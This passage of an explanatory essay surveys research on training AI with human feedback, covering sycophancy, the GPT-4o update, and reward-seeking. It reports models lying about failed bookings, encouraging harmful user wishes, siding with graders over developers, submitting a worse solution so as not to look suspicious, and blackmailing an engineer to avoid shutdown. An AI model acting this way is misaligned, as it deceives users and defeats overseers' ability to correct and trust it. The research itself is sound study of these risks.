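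Some participants watched the old and new versions of the agent on the board they had just corrected. When an update made the agent worse overall, they chose the better version only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Some of these updates may have looked good on that one board. Other participants watched both versions on the board where their scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time. People can evidently recognise a harmful change if they see the right example. But the researchers used the true score to find that example, and a trainer who had that score wouldn't need to supply a reward.

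Breaking a large judgment into small ones can also help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. The system divides the request into a tree of topics and asks multiple-choice questions about each. Users can also say that they don't care or don't know. Their answers shape the later questions and the final specification.

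The researchers measured what share of the intended requirements each specification met. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, their method met 55 percent, compared with 36 percent after an ordinary conversation. Part of this gain reflects a weak comparison, because Google's own coding tool met 46 percent without asking any questions. A language model played the users in every test but one, in which a single non-expert worked through 10 cases and the specifications improved as the questions went on.

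The user of such a system never judges the whole result. Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding can grow as answers accumulate, leaving the system confident in the wrong goal.

### Asking for fewer judgments

People could grade a learner's actions instead of grading 10 thoughts a second. If a care robot takes one noticeable action a minute, it takes 1,440 a day, and one person could grade them all in 72 minutes at 3 seconds each. But training would then influence the robot's thoughts only through the actions they led to, so Byrnes's objection about undetected lies would apply no matter how many raters there were.

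A system can also ask people only about cases where it is uncertain, as Christiano and colleagues did by choosing cases where their reward models disagreed. For example, the question is worth asking if three models give estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the chance that a person will prefer clip A, but probably not if all three give 0.9. Asking about one case in 1,000 would reduce 864,000 judgments a day to 864, or about 43 minutes of work, and a learner running 100 times faster would need 9 raters.

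A system that asks people only when its models disagree gets no correction when all the models make the same confident mistake. If every model has learned that a clear floor means a tidy room, the system won't ask about a room with toys under the sofa. The cases it does ask about are also likely to be close calls, where people most often reverse their own judgments.

Programmers can further reduce the number of questions people must answer by labelling obviously bad behaviour themselves. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) let simulated robots move at random and gave all of this behaviour the lowest possible reward before anyone judged a clip. This significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments and never significantly harmed it. It also helped when 16 people provided the feedback, with only 40 or 48 comparisons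 per training run. The method depends on random behaviour being nearly always bad, which is true for a robot trying to walk but less true for one choosing what to cook.

A reward model reduces the amount of human judging the most, since it can predict a person's judgments millions of times, as one did for the backflip. Developers lose the person's own reaction to each new situation, and how much this matters depends on how well the model predicts that reaction. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* learned from people's strong preferences between two chatbot answers, one of which drew on the user's personal memories. A language model first compared the answers on features such as whether they made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The reward model then learned how much weight people gave to each feature.

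| Who or what predicted the user's choice | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The same user, three days earlier (strong preferences only) | 73.9% |
| Reward model trained on other users' choices | 72.8% |
| Language model asked directly | 59.6% |
| Existing general-purpose reward models, on average | 58.8% |

The trained reward model did about as well as people's own earlier choices, so it may have little room to improve on this kind of question. This result is based on only 46 comparisons.

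In the third row, an AI rater replaces people. It can work as fast as the learner, but here it was not much better than guessing, even though it could read the user's memories. It favoured personalised answers substantially more often than the users did. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer in 39 percent of cases and the other one in 42 percent, and called the rest a tie.

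Byrnes also sees a problem with using AI raters for very capable learners, because an AI, like a person, could not read the thoughts of an equally capable AI in real time. Developers might try a chain in which each AI supervises a slightly more capable one, but they would still need another way to make the first AI safe.

### Simulated raters and real ones

Experimenters often replace human raters with a program that answers from the true reward and never gets bored or misreads a clip. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024, excluding work on language models. Fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Of those that had, only 41 percent, or about nine studies, included non-experts. Much of the evidence that these methods need little feedback therefore comes from simulated raters.

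Kharyal and colleagues compared simulated and human ratings using R4, their method for learning a reward from ratings. R4 adjusts the reward model until it ranks clips in the same order as the ratings do. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. The simulated rater gave similar ratings to clips with similar true rewards, and the researchers gave R4 equal numbers of clips at each rating level. In contrast, some people used a level for only one clip, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

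Learners trained on the human ratings nevertheless performed only slightly worse, which suggests that a suitable method can cope with untidy ratings. But the instructions had described good and bad behaviour in some detail, including how to rank typical clips, and participants could skip any clip they were unsure about. People who have to decide for themselves what counts as good may disagree more.

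### Feedback from people who use the system

Developers can avoid hiring raters by training a system on feedback from its users, who are already watching it. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) observes that real users are often reluctant to give explicit feedback. Developers can instead look for feedback in ordinary conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on users' natural comments improved both personalisation and reasoning, although the training used a fixed set of conversations, so the system did not keep learning from its users. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that users' behaviour mainly taught an agent to make better recommendations, while their comments taught it to address their concerns.

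The choice of signal made a difference in a Japanese shopping mall, where Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, ran a small talking robot for 12 days. It gave directions and chatted, and at the start of each conversation it chose one of six speaking styles, which varied in speed and detail. The researchers trained it separately on three signals, with 480 conversations for each:

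- a satisfaction rating of 6 or 7 out of 7
- a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye
- a conversation with at least two exchanges

Each signal led the robot to favour different styles. The researchers set the threshold for satisfaction at 6 because visitors in earlier studies had given such high ratings that a threshold of 5 would have counted most conversations as successes. For the other two signals, three researchers watched each conversation live and voted on whether it had succeeded. People could judge fast enough because the robot made only one decision per conversation, but these two signals needed three observers. The study can't show how much the robot gained by learning, because most of the data on choosing styles at random came from holidays, when the mall had different visitors.

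In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a system that keeps learning from its users for much longer. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Programs played the users, and some runs lasted a simulated year. When the model judged its own shopping, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp therefore built a separate model to interpret the users' reactions. An early version treated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. Its successor also mistook polite reactions for success, and three of the five learners that relied on it collapsed.

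The final version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five learners performed about as well as one trained on the true outcomes. They then declined slowly because their lessons, though still correct, were too few, and by day 60 they were no better than learners that judged themselves.

In another set of tasks, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. The interpreting model read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. More feedback from the same customers would not have solved this, because none of them could see the result.

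## Does the learner want what the trainer meant, or only approval?

Customers may thank an agent for mistakes they can't see. Similarly, when OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons in 2017 to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

This takes no cunning on the learner's part. Let s be the real situation, o(s) the picture the camera gives of it, and J the trainer's judgment of that picture. Then

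reward = J(o(s))

If two situations look the same to the trainer, they get the same reward, however careful the trainer is. Suppose that early in training a robot hand grasps the object in 2 attempts out of 100 and merely covers it in 20. If both look like a grasp, covering the object earns ten times as much total reward, so training makes covering more common.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. This kind of fix works on a learner that has picked up a bad movement, but one that had come to want approval might look for another way to fool them. The hand probably had no concept of a judge, but language models have learned from a lot of text about people who give grades and ratings.

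### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that used these marks as an additional reward. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

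OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, which had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. As with the fitness assistant's weights, a modest shift in the mixture of reward signals can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

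Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But the user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have shown whether they were right. It released the update based on the users' ratings, which it later called the wrong decision.

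OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. The episode shows that approval from a very large number of real people can fail to reveal a fault that the developers consider serious. It doesn't show that GPT-4o wanted approval, because the model may only have acquired an ingratiating manner.

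### Training on ratings from susceptible users

An experiment from the year before had isolated the effect of ratings, which the GPT-4o update mixed with other causes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now outdated model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated conversations and away from badly rated ones.

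| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
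| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded it. This is unrealistic for the therapy setting, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2 percent of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

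Suppose each of 100 users gives +1 or −1, and two of them want encouragement to take drugs. A model that encourages everyone gets a total of −96, one that encourages nobody gets +96, and one that encourages only those two gets +100. The model with the highest total therefore behaves well towards the other 98 users, which makes the harm hard to find. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as it had before training.

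Attempts to prevent the harm worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even as much as 75 percent of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on harmful advice in the therapy setting. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming success, but the model began to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

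Williams and colleagues then had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This looks more like rationalizing a learned habit than planning to collect ratings, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users rate replies this way. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual questions and code.

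### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias in people's ratings passes into a model's behaviour. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees with it 20 percent of the time. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward is therefore higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each unit increase in β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

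| β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters chose the correction in 40 percent of comparisons, but the heavily trained model gives it in only 6 percent of its answers. If the raters had slightly preferred the correction, the same process would have made agreement rarer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how publicly available reward models score replies to a user who has suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The correcting replies had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing replies had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 percent. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher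 average and fell on the others.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked a question also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that match it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the bias is a particular problem for thumbs-up marks, which come from the person who asked.

Newer work suggests that raters want flattery less than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three large collections of human comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 among users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which was collected in five countries. In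 many of these cases the user was right, so a good answer would have agreed.

Chatbot Arena voters and Community Alignment raters differed most when the user had made an unjustified moral claim. The voters then favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the raters leaned slightly against it. Whether training on human reward produces flattery seems to depend heavily on who the humans are and what they were asked to do.

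Flattery also has causes that involve no human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with rules that played those values down. Placing a profile of the user before the question, with no training, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

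In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which sycophancy begins. They tested 13 model versions from five training lineages. Even the versions that had only learned to predict text leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. No trainer had rewarded this deference, so the models must have acquired it from text.

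The results were different when the researchers responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models that had only learned to predict text gave up their answer in at most 20 percent of cases for nearly every group of questions. The released versions generally gave up more than half of the answers they had held weakly, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly.

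A model may learn to drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects, as if it craved approval, without ever being rewarded for pleasing anyone. Yao and colleagues found that in the Tülu 3 models this tendency was strongest after developers had trained them to imitate example answers, before preference training, which then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage of training. The study used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models, so the largest current systems may differ.

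### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Flattery alone can't show what a model is after. A more direct test changes what the model believes will earn reward and leaves everything else the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training:

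1. They made two copies of the same version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

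| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version sided with the grader, and in some cases it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The researchers found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether code should use double quotes. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users and developers, but its choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve a grader.

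Training a model to cheat strengthened the effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

This is the best evidence so far that rewards can teach a model to care about what its grader wants, but it has limits. The o3 versions were trained for capabilities and had no safety training, so they were not the product OpenAI released. Their grader was an automated process, not a person. Højmark and colleagues also say they can't tell whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

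### Why a planner might want the button pressed

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines programmers connecting the reward function of a brain-like AI to a physical button on the wall, which a person presses when satisfied. Byrnes expects the AI, if it is a capable planner, to come to want the person to press the button, much as someone who has tried an addictive drug a few times wants more of it.

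The argument depends on credit assignment. If the learner can see the button, seeing a press comes just before every reward, while good work comes before only some of them. Suppose a tidying robot receives a reward of 1 after each press, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the trainer checks half of the tidied rooms and presses the button for each one checked. The value of seeing a press settles at 1, and the value of a tidy room at 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If the robot then learns that pestering the trainer would produce a press 80 percent of the time, it will value pestering at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and stop tidying.

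Game-playing programs need a huge number of rewards to learn a strategy, but Byrnes thinks a good planner would need only a few presses of the reward button. A person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can work out how to get there again, even if roadworks have changed the bus route. For this to work, the planner must already understand the world fairly well, and its other rewards must be weaker than the one from the button.

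Such a learner would be useful as long as good work was the easiest way to get the button pressed. Byrnes expects that once it could manipulate people or take control of the button, it would. It might force people to press the button, or build a robot to do it. He doesn't claim to know which, because that depends on how the learned value function responds to situations unlike any in training.

The trainer could also hide the reward button by pausing the AI after it sends an email, scoring the email, and delivering the reward before the AI resumes. Sending a good email would then feel satisfying in itself, as eating does to a hungry person. Hiding the button removes the most obvious wrong target for credit assignment, but Byrnes still thinks the plan would end badly.

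### Punishing only the lies that someone detects

The second argument applies even if the learner never thinks about a button. A trainer who punishes lying can punish only the lies they notice. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that the learner therefore gets consistent rewards for following the rules except when it can get away with breaking them, but inconsistent rewards for always following them.

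Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6, a lie that works earns 1, and a lie that the trainer detects earns −1. If the trainer detects 60 percent of lies, lying earns an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so a learner that can't tell which lies will work does better by being honest. But if the learner can estimate the chance q that the trainer will detect a particular lie, it can expect that lie to earn 1 − 2q, which is more than honesty earns whenever q is below 0.2. As the learner gets better at predicting its trainer, the same rewards that once trained it to be honest begin to train it to lie selectively. Silver and Sutton want to use signs of distress for correction, but these have the same weakness, since a learner can reduce them either by not causing distress or by keeping people from showing it.

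A trainer could set traps, giving the learner what look like safe opportunities to cheat and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes doubts that this would remove the motive to cheat. A prisoner who has been caught and punished after several escape attempts learns which attempts are likely to fail, but he still wants to be free. If a riot left the gates open and the guards dead, he would walk out.

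The comparison assumes part of what Byrnes needs to show. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, while a learner whose early training made it honest might have no such desire to act on if it got the chance. Byrnes would answer that a learner has to break rules sometimes to learn that they are rules, and that some violations will succeed and bring reward.

Byrnes argues that a learner could pick up the lesson "don't lie unless nobody will notice", even though "don't lie" is simpler, because game-playing programs easily learn rules with exceptions. For example, they learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

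One model has already shown behaviour of the kind Byrnes describes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model once gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a single case, but the model was plainly considering the chance of being caught.

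### The case that reward shapes habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it, so we shouldn't assume that a learner will come to pursue its reward. If a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot is probably attending to the rubbish, so it becomes better at noticing rubbish and more inclined to pick it up.

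If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself. But that would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. A robot that cares about getting rubbish into the bin therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that training need not produce one just because it selects for high reward, as some people expect. Turner points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. And if an agent is rewarded in training only when it bins rubbish, training selects for binning rubbish just as strongly as for seeking reward.

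Turner's account also fits people who refuse addictive drugs, Byrnes's own example of a value function at odds with the reward. A reader of Byrnes's essay on the reward button noted that many addicts want to stop wanting the drug, and suggested that a very intelligent learner might likewise regard its desire for the button as foreign and remove it. Byrnes replied that addicts have other drives that compete with the drug. A programmer could switch off the AI's other drives before introducing the button, so that nothing would compete with it.

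The drug example supports Turner less when the reward comes from a trainer. Most people who refuse the drug have never tried it, and both writers think that matters. Byrnes says the AI must receive a few button presses before it wants more, and Turner would keep the button away from a young learner for the same reason. But a trainer who teaches with a button gives the learner experience of the reward from the first day. Turner thinks that what this experience teaches depends on what the learner was thinking about, while Byrnes thinks it depends on what most reliably came just before the reward.

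In a note added in 2023, Turner also limited the claim to learners that adjust their policy directly, without a model of the world to plan with. Byrnes is mainly concerned with planners, so both could be right about the learners they have in mind. Language models don't fit either description neatly. Developers adjust the models' policies directly, but the models can plan in words and have learned what a reward is before reinforcement learning starts. So a thought such as "the grader will like this" can occur early in training, and reward can strengthen it in the way Turner describes.

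### What models inherit from human text

Byrnes accepts that today's chatbots are much less dangerous than this argument suggests. They get most of their abilities, and much of their good conduct, from learning to predict human text. Training on human ratings then makes their answers more polite and relevant, but developers keep the changes small. Otherwise, the model would learn to produce harmless nonsense that the reward model happened to score highly, such as the word "bean" over and over.

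Yao and colleagues' results support the idea of inheritance, but also show that what models inherit is mixed, since the models learned from human text to defer to a confident professor who was wrong. Williams and colleagues mention another reassuring result. Denison and colleagues set up a series of training tasks to lead models from flattery to tampering with their own reward, and the models did tamper, but only very rarely.

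Byrnes expects this protection to weaken as developers rely more on automatically checked rewards, which would gradually dilute what the model learned from people. The grader's growing influence during o3's training fits that prediction. But breaking a promise in a coding task is very different from seizing power, and the o3 result provides little evidence about whether one would lead to the other.

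### What would tell the two sides apart

Evidence that a learner does not seek reward would not show that it had understood its trainer. Byrnes points out that a fitness assistant that forced its user to exercise might care about the step count itself rather than reward. The example comes from a discussion of *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay that models mathematically how reward-seeking might emerge.

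The essay predicts that reward-seeking should increase as training tasks become more varied. A habit of asking what the grader wants can be useful in every task, while a skill such as packing boxes helps in only a few. With one kind of task, the specific skill may improve quickly enough to dominate. With more varied tasks, all of them reinforce the general habit, so it can come to dominate even if it was very rare at first. This assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay proposes testing the prediction by training small language models on different numbers of tasks. If reward-seeking didn't increase with variety, that would support Turner's view.

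Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes what it calls an honest test. Developers would give a model real control over its own training inside a sealed computer system, tell it so truthfully, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward should do so if it believed them. If models repeatedly refused and finished their work, that would be evidence that they don't pursue reward for its own sake. Such refusals would not rule out a model that behaved well in order to be released, and training models to pass the test would soon make it useless.

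Testing the disagreement about credit assignment requires a different experiment. Researchers could train two planning robots on the same task with the same rewards, but let only one see the button and the trainer pressing it. They could then offer each robot a way to get the button pressed without doing the task. If only the robot that had seen the button took the offer, Byrnes would be right about where the credit goes, and hiding the button would be worthwhile. If neither took it, Turner's account would be more plausible, at least for robots of that ability.

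Researchers could also return to the robot hand, using a learner capable enough to understand what a camera does. They would train it with a fixed camera, then let it move the camera without further reward. A learner that had only learned a movement would probably ignore the camera. One that wanted to grasp the object might move the camera to see its own fingers better. One that wanted approval would look for an angle that makes the hand appear to hold the object when it doesn't.

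## Does the learned motive last when the trainer stops?

A learner that wants only approval has no reason to keep working once the trainer leaves. Suppose the trainer rewards the tidying robot for a month by pressing a button, then stops. If the robot soon stops tidying, the button affected its behaviour only while someone was pressing it. If it keeps tidying the same room in the same way, it may just have a habit, which will fail when somebody moves the furniture. The training has changed what the robot wants only if the robot still has something that scores a tidy room as good, so that it can learn to tidy rooms the trainer never saw.

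### A caregiver that leaves

Children often go on sharing their toys when the parent who praised them for it isn't there. But a reinforcement learner normally drops behaviour that no longer brings a reward. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) used a small simulation to study how such behaviour could last.

The learner's world is a grid of 25 squares, with a green goal square and three blocks in the way. At each step the learner either turns, which has no penalty, or moves forward one square, which has a penalty of 0.045. A caregiver, which plays the trainer's part, gives a reward of 0.4 when the learner reaches the green square, and the program then rearranges the grid. Each episode lasts 20 steps. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, but the learner keeps learning.

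When the caregiver stayed throughout, an ordinary reinforcement learner came close to the best possible score. When the caregiver left halfway, the learner's score quickly fell to zero. The rewards for a walk of four squares, ignoring the small discount for later rewards, show why:

| | Walk four squares to the goal | Turn on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver present | 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 | 0 |
| Caregiver gone | −0.18 | 0 |

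With the caregiver gone, every walk reduces the learner's reward, so it does best by staying where it is. It unlearned the task only because training continued after the caregiver left. Otherwise, it would have kept walking to green squares out of habit.

### Learning to predict the caregiver

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner a reward model of its own. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores the rewards it receives and trains a neural network to predict them from the situation and the action, much as TAMER does. Most steps bring no reward from the caregiver, so the researchers balanced the training examples to include enough of the steps that did. The learner's total reward is

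reward = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the prediction takes over when the caregiver leaves.

Across ten runs, this learner kept reaching green squares as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could not have memorised the answers, because the goal, the blocks and the learner can start in about 4 million different arrangements, and the learner took at most 120,000 steps before the caregiver left.

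A harder test checked whether the internal reward could teach the learner something new. The caregiver trained the learner on grids with one block, then left, and the learner practised on grids with five blocks using only its internal reward. The researchers scored it by the rewards the caregiver would have given. They compared it with a "frozen" learner, which stopped learning when the caregiver left, and an "oracle", which still received the caregiver's true rewards on the new grids. The learner with the internal reward did significantly better than the frozen one. Its score was not significantly different from the oracle's, but with only ten runs, the test could easily have missed a small difference. The researchers also chose a few layouts by hand, and the learner with the internal reward beat the frozen one on all but one of them, where every learner was already doing as well as possible.

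Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a reward model can generalise better than a policy because it only has to judge a single step, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right. One new wall can make that sequence fail, but it doesn't change what counts as reaching the goal.

The grid's design also helped, because the green square appeared in a random place each time and no particular location could be rewarded in its place. In the original CoinRun levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a reward model trained on them might have learned to reward reaching the end wall instead of the coin. The learner would then have kept the wrong motive after its trainer left.

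### Too little time with the caregiver

The study's clearest failure came when the researchers trained the reward model on too little feedback, one twelfth as much as before. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. In one example, it went round in a loop without touching the green square, because the model's errors made the loop rewarding. This is reward hacking, where the faulty proxy is the learner's own reward model. The caregiver had never rewarded loops, although untrained people often do so by accident.

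The researchers could see the failure because they still knew the caregiver's rule and could count the goals. Anyone who looked only at the internal reward would have thought the learner was improving.

Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's squared error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner use this result to propose that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more reward no longer justifies the effort of giving it. That effort is easy to estimate from the trainer's time, but the benefit depends on situations the learner has not met yet. They suggest that, for people, cultural evolution could have found a reasonable average over many generations. The developer of a care robot has no such history to draw on.

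### Moving a boulder for someone else

In a final experiment, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping a second player reach a green square. A boulder blocked the player's only path, but the learner could move it. The caregiver gave the reward only once the player arrived. After the caregiver left, an ordinary learner stopped helping, while one with an internal reward model kept helping in grids it had not seen. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people feel when they do something kind.

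The comparison is generous to the internal model because the model had learned to reward the other player's arrival at a green square, and in these grids the player was always trying to reach one. The training gave the learner no reason to clear the way for a player who wanted to go somewhere else.

The result also depended on rewarding the right event. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a person would more naturally praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, since its part of the job is then over. A learner that took this praise literally would come to value moving boulders. It would keep that motive after the caregiver left, and would move boulders that weren't in anyone's way with nobody there to notice.

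### What a grid can show

A grid is useful for studying whether learned behaviour persists because researchers know exactly what the caregiver wanted and can keep scoring the learner after the caregiver leaves. The experiments show that a learned reward model can be enough to prevent unlearning, and without one the behaviour can disappear completely.

These results are much weaker evidence about human trainers, because the caregiver was a rule in the program. It applied the same standard every time, without fatigue or changes of mind, and the learner had no way to mislead it. It responded to one visible event, while a nurse who rewards a care robot may be responding to honesty, comfort and privacy at once. Only a small penalty for moving competed with the caregiver's reward. A robot whose owner rewards speed would have a stronger incentive to depart from what its trainer taught it. The learner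 also could not alter its reward model, as a more capable learner might.

### Freezing the reward model or letting it learn

After the caregiver left, the learner's policy kept changing, but its reward model had no new rewards to learn from. The model therefore kept the old standard and every mistake in it, and the policy had plenty of time to learn to exploit those mistakes. A frozen model can also go out of date. If the tidying robot's trainer stops before a baby joins the household, the model will still reward putting marbles in a low basket, where the baby can reach them.

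A reward model that keeps learning could correct such mistakes, but it needs data. New judgments from the trainer would be best, which is why Christiano and colleagues collected them throughout training. Without a trainer, a careless design might treat the lack of a judgment as a reward of 0. Suppose the model starts by predicting a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square, and each unrewarded visit lowers the prediction by a tenth. After eight visits the prediction has fallen to 0.17. A four-square walk carries a penalty of 0.18, so the learner stops going, just as it did without a reward model. Byrnes's proposed circuit for sympathy avoids this problem by learning only while another person is there.

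The model could instead train on its own predictions, but these contain no new information about what the trainer wanted, and the training would treat any error in them as correct. When Kongsilp's shopping agent judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse.

A learner's motives can change after training ends even if its reward model stays the same, because its value function keeps changing. A care robot that a nurse trained to find patients' relief rewarding might discover, a year after the nurse leaves, that sedatives work faster than conversation. It would then prefer plans that use sedatives, even though its reward model had not changed.

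This matters most for the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, which would have no boundary between training and use. Today's language models can use new information within a conversation without changing their networks, but a brain changes as it learns. Byrnes thinks a powerful AI will need to learn as a brain does, since a person who couldn't would have severe amnesia. He compares the problem of keeping such an AI's motives stable to that of a new president who sincerely wants to stay honest. The president can give an honest accountant the passwords to every bank account and meet regularly with a sensible friend, but can't decide now what he or she will want later.

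A developer might save a copy of the AI while it is behaving well and let that copy veto the later version's decisions. Byrnes considers this reasonable but not sufficient, because the later version might learn to fool the copy. The later version might also have changed for the better, and the copy would then block good decisions. People revise their values too, for example when they read an essay and start to care about bees, and few would want to rule that out. Someone therefore has to judge the new motives on their merits, because the amount of change doesn't show whether a learner has changed for the worse or the better.

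### Evidence from Claude

Research on Anthropic's Claude models tests whether good behaviour carries over to very different situations, though mostly with training on text instead of human reward. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. They attribute this mainly to gaps in the models' safety training, which was mostly RLHF on ordinary conversations. This training had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for models that used tools and acted on their own.

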